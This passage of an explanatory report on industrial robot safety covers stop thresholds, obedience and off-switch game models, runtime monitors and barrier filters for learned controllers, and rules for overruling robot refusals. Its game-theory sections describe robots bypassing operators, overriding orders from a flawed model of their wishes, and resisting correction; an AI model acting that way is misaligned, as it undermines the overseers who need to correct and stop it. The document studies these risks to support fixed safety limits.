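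The worst detector can still be useful if the robot relies on it only when danger is more likely. Suppose that after someone has opened the gate, the chance that a person is still inside at the next start order is 1 in 10,000. An alarm then means a 9% chance of harm, 90 times the threshold. An engineer could therefore have the robot act on this detector's alarms only at the first start after the gate has opened. The robot would then ignore a correct alarm about someone who had climbed over the fence, so the fence would need its own sensor.

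The figure of one dangerous order in 10 million is the hardest to know, because a single factory may never see enough injuries to measure it. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* recommends testing how much a result changes when uncertain values change. With the best detector in the table, an alarm means a 9% chance of harm if one order in a million is dangerous, but just under 0.1% if one in 100 million is. An engineer who considers these two figures equally likely should use their average, about one in 2 million, which gives about a 5% chance of harm after an alarm. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale, one in 10 million, would be too low. Not knowing how common dangerous orders are can therefore be a reason to stop more readily.

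### When stopping can also injure someone

The simple rule assumes that a stop costs only money and always prevents the injury. Neither is true of every robot. Djulbegovic and colleagues include both complications in their medical version, where the threshold rises with the harm a treatment does and falls with how well it works. The equivalent for a robot is

threshold = (S + r × L) / (e × L),

where r is the probability that the stop itself injures someone and e is the share of injuries that the stop prevents.

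Suppose a robot is pouring molten metal. Halting mid-pour has a 1 in 500 chance of splashing someone and prevents only 80% of the injuries the order would cause, because some metal has already left the ladle. With the same costs as before, the threshold is (2,000 + 4,000) / 1,600,000, or about 0.4%, so an alarm that means a 1% chance of harm still justifies halting. If the chance of a splash is 1 in 100, the threshold rises to 1.4%, and the robot should finish the pour despite the same alarm.

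A better safe state lowers the threshold. If tipping the ladle upright before halting cut the risk of a splash to 1 in 10,000, the threshold would fall to 0.14%, and the robot could stop on much weaker evidence. Spending money on a safer stop may therefore do more good than spending it on a better detector.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also let a patient give the harms of treatment more or less weight than the harms of the disease. A factory might similarly count an injury that the robot causes by stopping as worse than one it causes by following orders, since an override looks more like the robot's fault. Doubling the weight of splash injuries in the first pouring example would raise the threshold from about 0.4% to 0.6%. The robot would then carry out some orders that were more dangerous than stopping, and shifting the blame would not help the injured worker.

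### What obedience costs when people make mistakes

Under the threshold rule, the programmer decides how much weight to give an injury and a stop. A robot with a discretionary override might instead have to learn what people value from the orders they give. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies whether such a robot should ever disobey.

In their model, a person orders an action at each step, and the robot then decides what to do. Both receive the same reward, which is a weighted sum of features of the action. In a factory, these might be speed, noise and wear on the tool. The robot can measure the features, but only the person knows the weights, so the robot has to estimate them from her past orders. She sometimes gives a worse order than she could have, and small mistakes are more common than large ones.

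Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot does what the person ordered. They define the autonomy advantage as the extra reward that the robot earns, on average, compared with following the order:

Δ = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action].

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. A robot can do better only by sometimes disobeying, but this can also make its advantage negative.

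"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model that makes the best use of all past orders does at least as well on average as an obedient robot, and that strict obedience is the best policy only if the person never errs. If she never errs, the action she orders is the best one under every set of weights that could explain her orders so far, so the robot can't find a better one. If she does err, the robot can eventually learn her weights well enough to recognise some of her mistakes. For example, if an operator has always ordered a slow polishing speed for glass and a fast one for steel, and one day orders the fast speed for glass, he has probably pressed the wrong button.

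Milli and colleagues then simulated the model with 10 possible actions and 10 features, drawing the weights and the features at random. The robot estimated the person's weights by choosing the ones that made the orders it had received most likely. It earned more reward than an obedient robot, and its obedience fell as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. When the person was more erratic, the robot's advantage was larger in the long run but took longer to appear, because her weights were harder to learn.

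These results depend on the robot having the right features. When Milli and colleagues removed some of them, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. An invented example shows why. An operator can send a painting robot along either of two routes, and he cares equally about speed and keeping fumes away from the next workstation.

| Route | Speed | Fumes | True value | Value to a robot that ignores fumes |
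|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow route, which the operator orders | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Fast route | 5 | −6 | −1 | 5 |

A robot that ignores fumes can only explain the order as a mistake, so it takes the fast route and scores 3 points lower than if it had obeyed. More experience with the same features may not help, because none of them measures the fumes the operator is trying to avoid.

Extra features caused much less harm. A robot with irrelevant features was more obedient than one with exactly the right features, and it still eventually reached the highest possible advantage. A designer who isn't sure whether fumes matter should therefore include them as a feature.

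The robot can also misjudge how often the person makes mistakes. This made no difference for the robot in the simulations, because the error changes all the estimated weights by the same factor and so doesn't affect the ranking of the actions. The theoretically best robot is more sensitive to this error because it combines the orders with its initial assumptions about the weights. If it estimates that the person gives orders almost at random, it relies mainly on those assumptions.

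### A trial period of obedience

A robot can sometimes detect that its model of what the operator wants lacks a feature. Suppose the model includes only speed, and the operator can order a slow, medium or fast setting. He may order fast because he wants speed, or slow because he wants the opposite, but no weight on speed makes medium the best of the three. If he keeps ordering medium, he must be making mistakes or care about something else.

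Milli and colleagues turned this idea into a test. The robot first obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it calculates whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its first. A robot with the right features would nearly always have obeyed, because almost any single order is the best choice under some set of weights. If the share of orders it would have obeyed falls noticeably below 100%, the robot is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimates.

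In the simulations, the test improved the results of robots that lacked features, and it did not worsen the long-run results of robots that had them all. It suits a factory in one respect, because a new robot would behave predictably at first and could override orders only after passing the test. But the test can detect a missing feature only if that feature affects the orders during the trial. If nobody enters the cell in those ten cycles, the orders contain no evidence about how much people matter. The robot also obeys harmful orders during the trial, so the fixed stops have to be in place from the start.

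*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a related method on a real arm with seven joints. The robot estimated how well its features could explain a person's demonstrations and corrections, and it learned less from those the features explained poorly. The method couldn't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave, and the experiments covered only simple movements with a few features. A robot with a very flexible model may also find some explanation for anything a person does, so it would get no warning that its model is wrong.

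### Why a robot might accept being switched off

A robot allowed to disobey when it expects a better result might also ignore an order to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch working.

In their game, the robot is considering an action that has a value U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only an estimate. The robot can act at once and bypass the switch, turn itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Being off is worth 0. A person who never errs allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. This can't be worse than the robot's best choice on its own:

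E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Suppose the robot's estimate is that the action has a 90% chance of gaining €100 and a 10% chance of losing €500.

| What the robot does | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +€100 | −€500 | €40 |
| Turns itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for the person | +€100 | 0 | €90 |

Waiting is worth €50 more than acting because the person prevents the bad outcome. If the robot were certain that the action was good, waiting and acting would both be worth €100, so it would have no reason to prefer either.

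Waiting is worth less if the person makes mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability q, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 90 − 140q euros, which is better than acting at once if she errs less than about 36% of the time. If the robot is surer, with a 99% chance of gaining €100 and a 1% chance of losing €500, waiting is better only if she errs less than about 5% of the time. A robot that is completely certain the action is good should act without waiting for anyone who ever errs.

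Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Compared with its best choice on its own, the robot gains from waiting

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U. Pr(C) is the probability that the person reverses what the robot would have done. Waiting is worth more if the robot is unsure and the person's decisions closely follow the action's value, and less if the robot has a strong expectation about that value and the person often reverses its choice. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

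A designer could make the robot so unsure that it always waits, but then it would be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot created the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. They also pointed out that a robot with another source of information about U might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds Carey's objection that a robot with a wrong model of the person's values or mistakes may resist correction even though its designers built it to be uncertain. The painting robot that ignored fumes had this kind of fault.

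An industrial robot's emergency stop should not depend on any of this, because it acts through the separate safety controller. The game is more useful for decisions such as whether a robot should ask before it begins an unusual job. If the robot is unsure what the operator wants and he usually knows, asking is worth the delay.

### When the robot and the person see different things

Unlike the person in the off-switch game, an operator outside the welding cell doesn't know whether the action is good, because he can't see the floor behind the fixture. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the game so that the person and the software each see only part of the situation.

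The main example is an assistant that deletes files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Version, which only the person sees | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

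If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. Running version 1.0 would be worth −1 on average, so she refuses, while running version 2.0 would be worth +2, so she agrees. The average result over all four combinations is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though she never makes a mistake and both want the same thing.

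Garber and colleagues prove that if either the operator or the robot has all the information the other has, that one can make the decision alone. This also holds if one of them can pass on everything it has observed. A factory could apply this by showing the operator the full camera image, so that he has the robot's evidence as well as his own. But the proof assumes a person who uses the evidence perfectly, and a real operator might glance at the image and miss the worker.

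Showing the person more, but not everything, can make the assistant wait for her less often, which is the opposite of the intended effect. In a variant where the version number is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the assistant always waits if the person sees only the first digit. If she sees the full number, the best assistant waits for one type of code and runs the other without asking. Together they can then run the code in every case except the most harmful one, which they could not do if the assistant always waited. Garber and colleagues found that letting the assistant send a limited message can also make it wait less. Adding a status display to a robot could therefore either increase or reduce the authority it needs to act on its own.

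In their model, the value of being off can also vary with the situation, so the model can represent a robot that is holding a load or pouring metal. As with the ladle, the robot may know better than the person whether stopping is safe.

### A warning that the operator has no reason to believe

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) applies similar ideas to a warehouse. A robot is about to take an item quickly from a high shelf. Its cameras and force sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. The robot can go ahead or ask her, and she can then let it proceed or stop it.

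The grasp is worth +430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator puts the chance that it is unsound at 30%, so she values the grasp at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. If she treats the robot's question as routine, she will tell it to go ahead. Asking would therefore lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask. The stack will probably fall into the aisle, even though the robot had the fact that mattered and the operator could have stopped the grasp.

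The problem disappears if the robot asks only when the bracket is damaged and the operator knows this. She then learns of the danger from the question and stops the grasp. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the robot estimates the chance that she would want to stop at more than 100 / 840, or about 12%.

A question is convincing only if the robot doesn't ask too often. On Tong's figures, the operator should stop the grasp if she thinks the chance of a damaged bracket is above 34%. Suppose that only one bracket in 1,000 is damaged, which is more realistic than 30%, and that the robot asks about every damaged one. If it also asks about more than one sound bracket in 500, an operator who knew the figures would be right to ignore it.

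The operator could also learn from accidents over repeated rounds. Tong calculates how long this would take, but in a factory each accident might injure someone. A simpler solution is to let the robot refuse. Tong's robot can only proceed or ask, because the model builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), which offers the same two choices. If the robot could keep the arm still until someone had inspected the shelf, the operator's first guess would no longer matter.

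### Missing facts and mistaken preferences in a factory

How useful these models are to a factory depends on why its orders go wrong. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examined 369 accidents in Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which robots injured operators. The most common direct cause was access to dangerous places or parts (148 cases, 40%). Another 13 (4%) happened because someone else operated the robot, which Lee and colleagues link to vague job descriptions and poor communication. A worker's operating error or a robot malfunction caused 35 (9%).

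These categories don't show who ordered the movement or what that person knew. But in many of the 148 access cases, whoever ordered it probably didn't know that someone was within reach. Milli and colleagues model a different kind of error, in which a person knows the situation and still orders the wrong thing. That fits at most part of the 35 cases. Nothing in the list suggests that robots often injured people because they had wrongly estimated how much an operator valued speed or quality.

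The obedience model therefore fits the welding cell poorly. In that model, the robot and the person see the same situation, and the robot only has to find out what the person wants. In the welding cell, the operator's wishes are obvious, but he can't see the floor. Garber and colleagues' model fits better, because the scanner may detect a shape that the operator can't see, while the operator may have seen the worker leave for lunch. The inspection in the refusal rule combines both kinds of information.

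All these models also assume that the person and the robot share the same goal. In a factory, the person who gives the order is often not the one who would be hurt, and he may have a production target to meet. If operators under pressure kept ordering starts without checking the floor, a robot that learned from their orders could wrongly infer that people place little value on checking. The programmer should therefore fix in advance the weight the robot gives to an injury, and no pattern of orders should be able to lower it.

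The robot can still defer to the operator on matters of preference. If he orders the right door first after a year of ordering the left one first, he may have made a mistake, or he may know that the left door is about to go back for repair. Neither choice would injure anyone, so the robot has little reason to override and should at most ask.

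## Keeping a learned controller inside limits it cannot change

Engineers can check a fixed task program before production starts because they know every movement in it. A learned controller generates each movement while the robot is running, based on what it learned from training data, so engineers don't have a complete list of movements to check in advance.

### From a list of movements to a trained model

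Many recent learned controllers are vision-language-action models, which turn images and language into motor control, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* explains. Such a model usually learns by imitating people who steer a robot through a task many times by remote control. In use, it receives camera images, joint positions and an order in ordinary language, such as "put the sponge into the basket". It outputs a short series of movements, the robot carries out some of them, and the model generates the next series from new images.

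A model that replans several times a second can produce a different path for every arrangement of parts on the table, so engineers can test only a sample of them. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) says that many of these models also generate movements by refining random numbers. The same image can therefore lead to different movements. To reproduce a fault, an investigator would need the random numbers as well as the images.

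Orders in ordinary language add to the difficulty because they can be ambiguous. "Clear the table" could mean putting the parts into a tray or sweeping them onto the floor, whereas a start button has one meaning. The model's training determines which of these the robot does, and since no programmer made the choice, nobody can look it up in the task program.

A general language model can also control a robot by writing code or sending commands to another controller. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller.

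### What learned controllers could do in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik. Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 worked on active production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It moved metal brackets from bins of loose parts to trays, in the order each vehicle needed. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded 96% of the time in the trial and filled gaps in the trays without help.

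Language models that were not built for robots do worse. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine of them control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, as Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. All nine models got full scores for steering around packages in a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. Across 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, they placed five dishes.

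The software that connects a model to a robot can matter as much as the model. In a separate experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 with a modified version, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. A factory that changes this software should therefore repeat its safety tests, even if the model stays the same.

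### Why a task success rate is not a safety failure rate

At the 4% failure rate in the Mercedes-Benz trial, a robot placing one bracket a minute would fail two or three times an hour. Most of these failures would probably leave a bracket in the wrong place and hurt nobody, so the 4% doesn't measure how often the robot is dangerous.

A robot can complete its task and still hit something on the way, so the other 96% weren't necessarily safe. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) measured both task completion and collisions in simulation. The widely used model π0.5 completed 63% of its tasks, but in 66% of runs it disturbed a nearby object that it should have left alone. It completed the task without disturbing the object in only 29% of runs, so it disturbed the object in more than half of its successful runs. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang,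 Chang and colleagues (2026) placed an obstacle in the way of a drawer that a real robot arm had to close. Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 closed the drawer in 14 of 20 runs and hit the obstacle in all 20.

Telling the model about a hazard may not help much. In a separate part of the Artificial Analysis test, researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, but seven of the nine, including Astra, broke it at least once.

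The two rates also use different units, since task success is measured per attempt, while PL d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this by testing alone with 95% confidence, a factory would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. One robot running 6,000 hours a year would take 500 years. A fleet of 1,000 could do it in six months, but an update to the model might make the results obsolete.

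Even a robot's long record in one factory may not apply to the next. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a robot that could walk on almost every surface its makers tried but tripped on an unusually rough carpet.

### A simple monitor that takes control away

Nobody can check a learned controller thoroughly enough, so engineers usually check a simpler controller that can take over from it. This design is called the Simplex architecture. It is the best-known form of run-time assurance, in which software checks a system's safety while it runs. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used the design to try out new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems.

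The control system has three parts. The learned controller does the work while the robot is well away from danger. A safe controller can do much less, but engineers have verified that it keeps the robot safe. A monitor switches control of the motors between the two. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to finish the job. For a robot arm, it may only need to brake.

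The monitor has to act before the robot reaches the boundary, because a moving arm can't stop instantly. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore separates admissible states, which break no safety limit, from recoverable states, from which the safe controller can still prevent a breach. An arm 15 cm from a steel post may be in an admissible state but not a recoverable one, because it is already moving too fast to stop in time.

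Suppose an arm must stay at least 0.1 m from the post. It approaches at its top speed of 1.5 m/s, and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second. It needs 1.5² / (2 × 5) = 0.225 m to stop, so its state is recoverable only if it is at least 0.325 m from the post. If the monitor checks 50 times a second, the arm can travel another 0.03 m between checks. The monitor must apply the brakes once the arm is within 0.355 m of the post, and it can do this without any information about the learned controller's goal or the reasons for its commands.

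This handover is a fixed stop, like the one at the welding cell's gate. Simplex extends the idea to machines that are unsafe to power off. For example, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system that uses a set manoeuvre, rolling and pulling up, to avoid hitting the ground.

The designer must also decide when the learned controller gets control back. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) has the monitor return control once the system has recovered. But if the arm brakes at 0.355 m, backs off to 0.36 m and resumes, the learned controller may drive it at the post again. Requiring a larger distance for resuming than for stopping would prevent some of these repeats. After repeated handovers, the robot should stay still until a person has found the cause.

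### Changing a movement as little as safety allows

A monitor of this kind gives the learned controller either full control or none. A control barrier function allows partial control. Its value, h, is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary of safety. A filter between the learned controller and the motors limits how fast h may fall, and the limit becomes stricter as h approaches zero.

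For the arm and the post, h can be the distance d minus the minimum distance d_min. The filter then permits an approach speed of at most

v = a(d − d_min),

where a is a constant that the engineer chooses. With a = 2 per second, d = 0.6 m and d_min = 0.1 m, the highest permitted speed is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 m/s. If the learned controller orders 1.5 m/s, the filter cuts this to 1.0 m/s. If it orders 0.7 m/s, the filter changes nothing.

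| Distance to the post | Highest permitted speed | Result of an order for 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 1.8 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 0.60 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.35 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.15 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0 | The arm stands still |

In theory, the arm approaches the 0.1 m limit without ever crossing it, but in practice this depends on a. The required braking is a times the speed, so at 1.5 m/s and a = 2, the arm must slow by 3 m/s every second, which its brakes can manage. With a = 10, the filter would not start braking until the arm was 0.25 m from the post, and would then require five times as much braking. The brakes could not slow the arm that quickly, and it would stop about 2.5 cm from the post instead of 10 cm.

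In three dimensions, the filter searches for the movement closest to the one ordered that still obeys the limit. If the learned controller orders 1.5 m/s towards the post and 0.4 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the post to 1.0 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The arm therefore curves around the post and may still reach its target.

If the obstacle is a person's hand moving towards the arm, the limit on the arm's approach speed drops by the hand's speed. With the hand 0.6 m away and moving at 0.4 m/s, the arm may approach at most at 0.6 m/s. If the hand moves at 1.6 m/s, the limit becomes −0.6 m/s, so the arm has to back away and could hit someone behind it. Near people, an integrator may prefer a filter that can only slow the arm, with a protective stop for when slowing isn't enough.

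### Where the filter fails

The calculation depends on an accurate distance measurement. Suppose a camera overestimates the distance by 0.2 m. When the arm touches the post, the measured distance is still 0.2 m, so the filter permits 0.2 m/s and the arm keeps pushing. The engineer can prevent this by adding the largest likely error to d_min, but then the arm must stay farther away from everything.

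A larger error occurs if the filter guards the wrong object. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model to name the one object most likely to be in the way, and a barrier function to keep the gripper away from it. They prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the model has named the right object and the camera data enclose all of it. Most of the remaining collisions in their tests came from errors in these steps, and in some others an unguarded part of the arm may have hit something. Agarwal used a similar method, and in six of 624 runs a plausible but wrong name made the filter guard a different object. A filter like this has a fixed rule for motion, but a trained model decides which object the rule applies to.

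Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, built a filter that protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Even in simulation with perfect sensing, the filter could not protect against obstacles that no sensor had observed, or against a held object that slipped far in the gripper.

Limits can also conflict and freeze the robot. If a part lies 5 cm from a wall and the arm must stay 10 cm from everything, the arm will stop short of the part and wait. Wilkinson and colleagues avoid this by removing the target object from the map of obstacles. But recognition software identifies the target, and if it mistook a hand for the target, the filter would let the arm touch the hand.

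People moving on both sides of the arm can create a worse conflict. The limit protecting one person may require the arm to back away to the left, while the limit protecting the other requires it to back away to the right, so no movement satisfies both. Agarwal's filter then logs the problem and carries out the learned controller's original order. That may be acceptable in an experiment, but a factory robot should make a protective stop.

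Finally, a barrier function needs a number that falls as danger increases, and not every danger has one. A robot pouring the wrong chemical into a tank may follow the same path, at the same distance from everything, as a robot pouring the right one. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) extends the method to hazards that are hard to describe geometrically, by learning the barrier from data. In a test where the robot had to move a bag without spilling its contents, it always lifted the bag and spilled them when it had no filter, but slid the bag along the table when it used the learned barrier.

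This could work for dangers that a camera can see as they develop. It doesn't help when two bottles look identical, and the barrier is as hard for engineers to check as the controller because it is also a trained model. For chemicals, a barcode reader that keeps the valve locked unless the label matches the recipe would be simpler and more dependable.

### Tests of filters on learned controllers

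The table shows how often learned controllers avoided collisions and completed their tasks in tests from 2025 and 2026. All the tests used versions of π0.5, but their results are not directly comparable because the researchers counted collisions differently.

| Test | Runs per setting | Collision-free, without and with filter | Task completed, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, simulated arm, still obstacles | 1,600 | 17% → 69% | 58% → 68% |
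| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulated arm, still obstacles | 1,600 | 23% → 91% | 49% → 56% |
| Agarwal, simulated arm, mostly moving obstacles | 3,744 | 34% → 73% | 63% → 61% |
| Agarwal, real arm, moving obstacles | 16 | 5 → 13 runs | 13 → 11 runs |
| Huang and colleagues, real arm, sponge into basket | 20 | 0 → 20 runs | 6 → 1 runs |

The filters prevented many collisions in every test. In the first two rows, they also helped the robot finish its work, partly because it no longer knocked over objects that then got in its way. But a filter that prevents more collisions doesn't always help the robot complete more work. When Wilkinson and colleagues tested Hu and colleagues' filter under their own rules, it allowed three times as many collisions as Wilkinson's full-arm filter, yet with each filter the robot completed the task without a collision in just over half of the runs.

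Huang and colleagues' filter prevented every collision, but with it on, π0.5 put the sponge into the basket in only one of 20 runs. The filter had pushed the arm into positions that never occurred in the demonstrations, and from there the model no longer produced useful movements. Huang and colleagues therefore retrained the model on the same number of demonstrations, but with more varied paths. With the filter on, the robot then completed the task in 13 of 20 runs after training on paths that curved or went to one side with nothing in the way, and in 15 of 20 after training on paths that went over or around an obstacle.

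The researchers also switched the filter off to test whether the new training was enough by itself. Without the filter, the share of collision-free runs fell from 100% to 80% with the first kind of training and to 65% with the second. With unfamiliar obstacles, it fell to 50% and 35%, respectively. This is some of the clearest evidence that a learned controller should not be the only protection against collisions.

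Römer and colleagues chose a different way to keep the model in familiar positions. Their filter can slow or stop the arm but never changes its path. Before each short movement, it calculates everywhere a person or object could get to in the meantime and checks that the arm could still stop safely. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last stopping motion that passed. On three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, the controller without a filter succeeded in 91% of runs on average. With the braking filter, it succeeded in 69% when no contact was allowed and 72% when gentle contact was allowed, compared with 4% with a barrier-function filter.

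These results are consistent once we consider whether the obstacle will move. Braking works well if the obstacle moves away, as a passing worker does. If a crate blocks the only direct path, the arm has to go around it, and a filter that can only brake will leave the arm stopped indefinitely. Braking also keeps the arm on the path it had already begun, which a nearby worker can predict more easily than a swerve.

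None of these tests provides nearly enough evidence for a safety function. Even with Wilkinson and colleagues' filter, the best in the large simulations, 9% of runs had a collision. Huang and colleagues had no collisions in 240 filtered runs with familiar obstacles, but the true rate could still be about one in 80. The filter should therefore be an extra layer above the safety controller and its scanners. Its main benefit is that the fixed stops beneath it have to act less often.

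### Whether a trained model may itself perform a safety function

Michael Bearman argues in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) that the safety system should be independent of the AI that steers the robots, though he accepts that AI can make a warehouse more productive. The tests above support him on collisions. An independent system also keeps working if the learned controller fails unexpectedly.

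The best argument on the other side is that simple sensors can't recognize some dangers. A trained model can sometimes tell the crouching worker from the jacket, or notice that a person is about to reach into the arm's path. According to Infobae, Gemini Robotics 2.5 includes a method for avoiding hazards by reviewing the robot's reasoning as it acts. In Google DeepMind's evaluations, this raised safe task completion by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. These are real gains, but they don't show how many runs remained unsafe, and a safety function has to limit that number.

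Companies that develop robots and the models that control them could sell more if a model could replace fences and scanners, while firms that make scanners and safety controllers benefit from rules that forbid this. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Google works with robot makers including Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots, and that OpenAI and Nvidia are also building robot models. Nvidia has moved into robot safety too, as Wang reports in *Nvidia targets robot safety as humanoids edge toward factory floors* (2026). A buyer should ask either kind of supplier for measured rates of dangerous failure.

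Much of the dispute disappears if a trained model may stop the robot but may never permit a movement that the fixed stops forbid. Suppose a scanner misses one person in 10,000 and a trained detector misses one in 20. If either can stop the arm, together they miss one person in 200,000 if their errors are unrelated, and at worst one in 10,000, as the scanner would alone. If the arm stops only when both detect someone, they miss about one person in 20. Only this second arrangement makes the factory depend on the trained model for its required performance level, as does line 3 of the welding cell's refusal rule, where image software can permit a start. The drawback of the first arrangement is that every false alarm from the detector causes a needless override.

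The learned controller must also be unable to change its own limits, such as the minimum distance or the top speed. This matters most for language models that write and run code, because a model might change a setting that slows down its task. The safety controller should store the limits and accept motion commands from the model, but not new settings. Only an authorised person should be able to change the limits. The EU's Machinery Regulation likewise requires a self-learning machine to stay within its defined task and movement space.

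## Deciding who may overrule the robot and who is liable

When an operator overrules a robot's refusal, the arm moves when its rule would have kept it still. The robot's limits remain in place, but for that one cycle the effect is much the same as removing them. The factory has to decide in advance who may overrule a refusal and which refusals they may overrule. It also needs to know who is liable if the refusal was correct.

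### Which refusals a user may reverse

Slavkovik and colleagues, who proposed the order of checks from feasibility to efficiency, also listed the refusals that a user should be able to reverse.

| Why the robot refuses | May the user reverse it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It can't do the task | No | Insisting doesn't make the task possible |
| Danger to the user | Yes | The user can accept a risk to himself |
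| Danger to other people or the surroundings | No | The people at risk haven't consented |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency | Protecting a person matters more than protecting a machine |
| The order is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | The machine is a tool, and the user takes responsibility |
| The robot has something better to do | In an emergency | Presumably, an urgent need outranks the robot's schedule |

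The rule about other people is the easiest to defend, because the operator can't accept a risk on behalf of the worker behind the fixture.

Danger to the machine is less simple, because a damaged robot may become unreliable and injure someone later. In an emergency, that later risk usually matters less than the immediate danger. If the only way to move the arm off a trapped worker would bend the welding gun, the arm should still be moved. Slavkovik and colleagues also ask who has the right to damage the robot. The operator doesn't own it, so the factory should tell him beforehand when he may damage it.

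They let users accept danger to themselves because protecting people against their own wishes can do more harm than good. Their example is a robot that refuses a risky approach the surgeon considers necessary. But the approach endangers the patient, not the surgeon, so by their own table the surgeon shouldn't be able to reverse the refusal unless the patient has agreed to the risk.

Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the operator should have no choice if compliance would directly and seriously harm the user or anyone else. One of their examples is a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to go while a driver is running a red light. She is the user, so the table would let her reverse the refusal. The two positions are compatible if users may accept a danger only when they know about it and the likely injury is slight. The owner doesn't know about the car, and it could kill her, so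 her case meets neither condition.

A factory also has reason to be strict about this row because an operator may accept a risk if he is afraid to say no to a supervisor who is waiting for the next car body.

The most lenient rule in the table covers illegal orders. Slavkovik and colleagues would let a user insist on one if he knows he is breaking a rule and accepts liability, like a taxi passenger who forces an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital. A factory shouldn't extend this to safety law, because that law mostly protects people other than the one giving the order.

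### Overruling the welding robot

Applied to the welding cell, with these changes, the table might look like this.

| Refusal | Who or what is at risk | Who may overrule it | What usually ends the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unidentified object behind the fixture | Another person | Nobody | Someone inspects the floor |
| Scanner fault | Another person | Nobody | Someone repairs the scanner |
| No program for the new car model | Nobody | Nobody | A programmer loads it |
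| A mistyped coordinate would drive the gun into the fixture | The robot | The shift supervisor, but only to free or protect someone | The operator corrects the coordinate |
| A technician inside the cell orders the arm closer to himself than the rule allows | The technician | The technician, if force limits rule out a serious injury | He steps back |
| The welding gun is due for cleaning | The quality of the weld | The operator | The robot finishes cleaning |

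The last row is more permissive than Slavkovik and colleagues would be, since they would require an emergency. A poor weld that inspectors will catch doesn't injure anyone, so the operator can decide whether to risk it.

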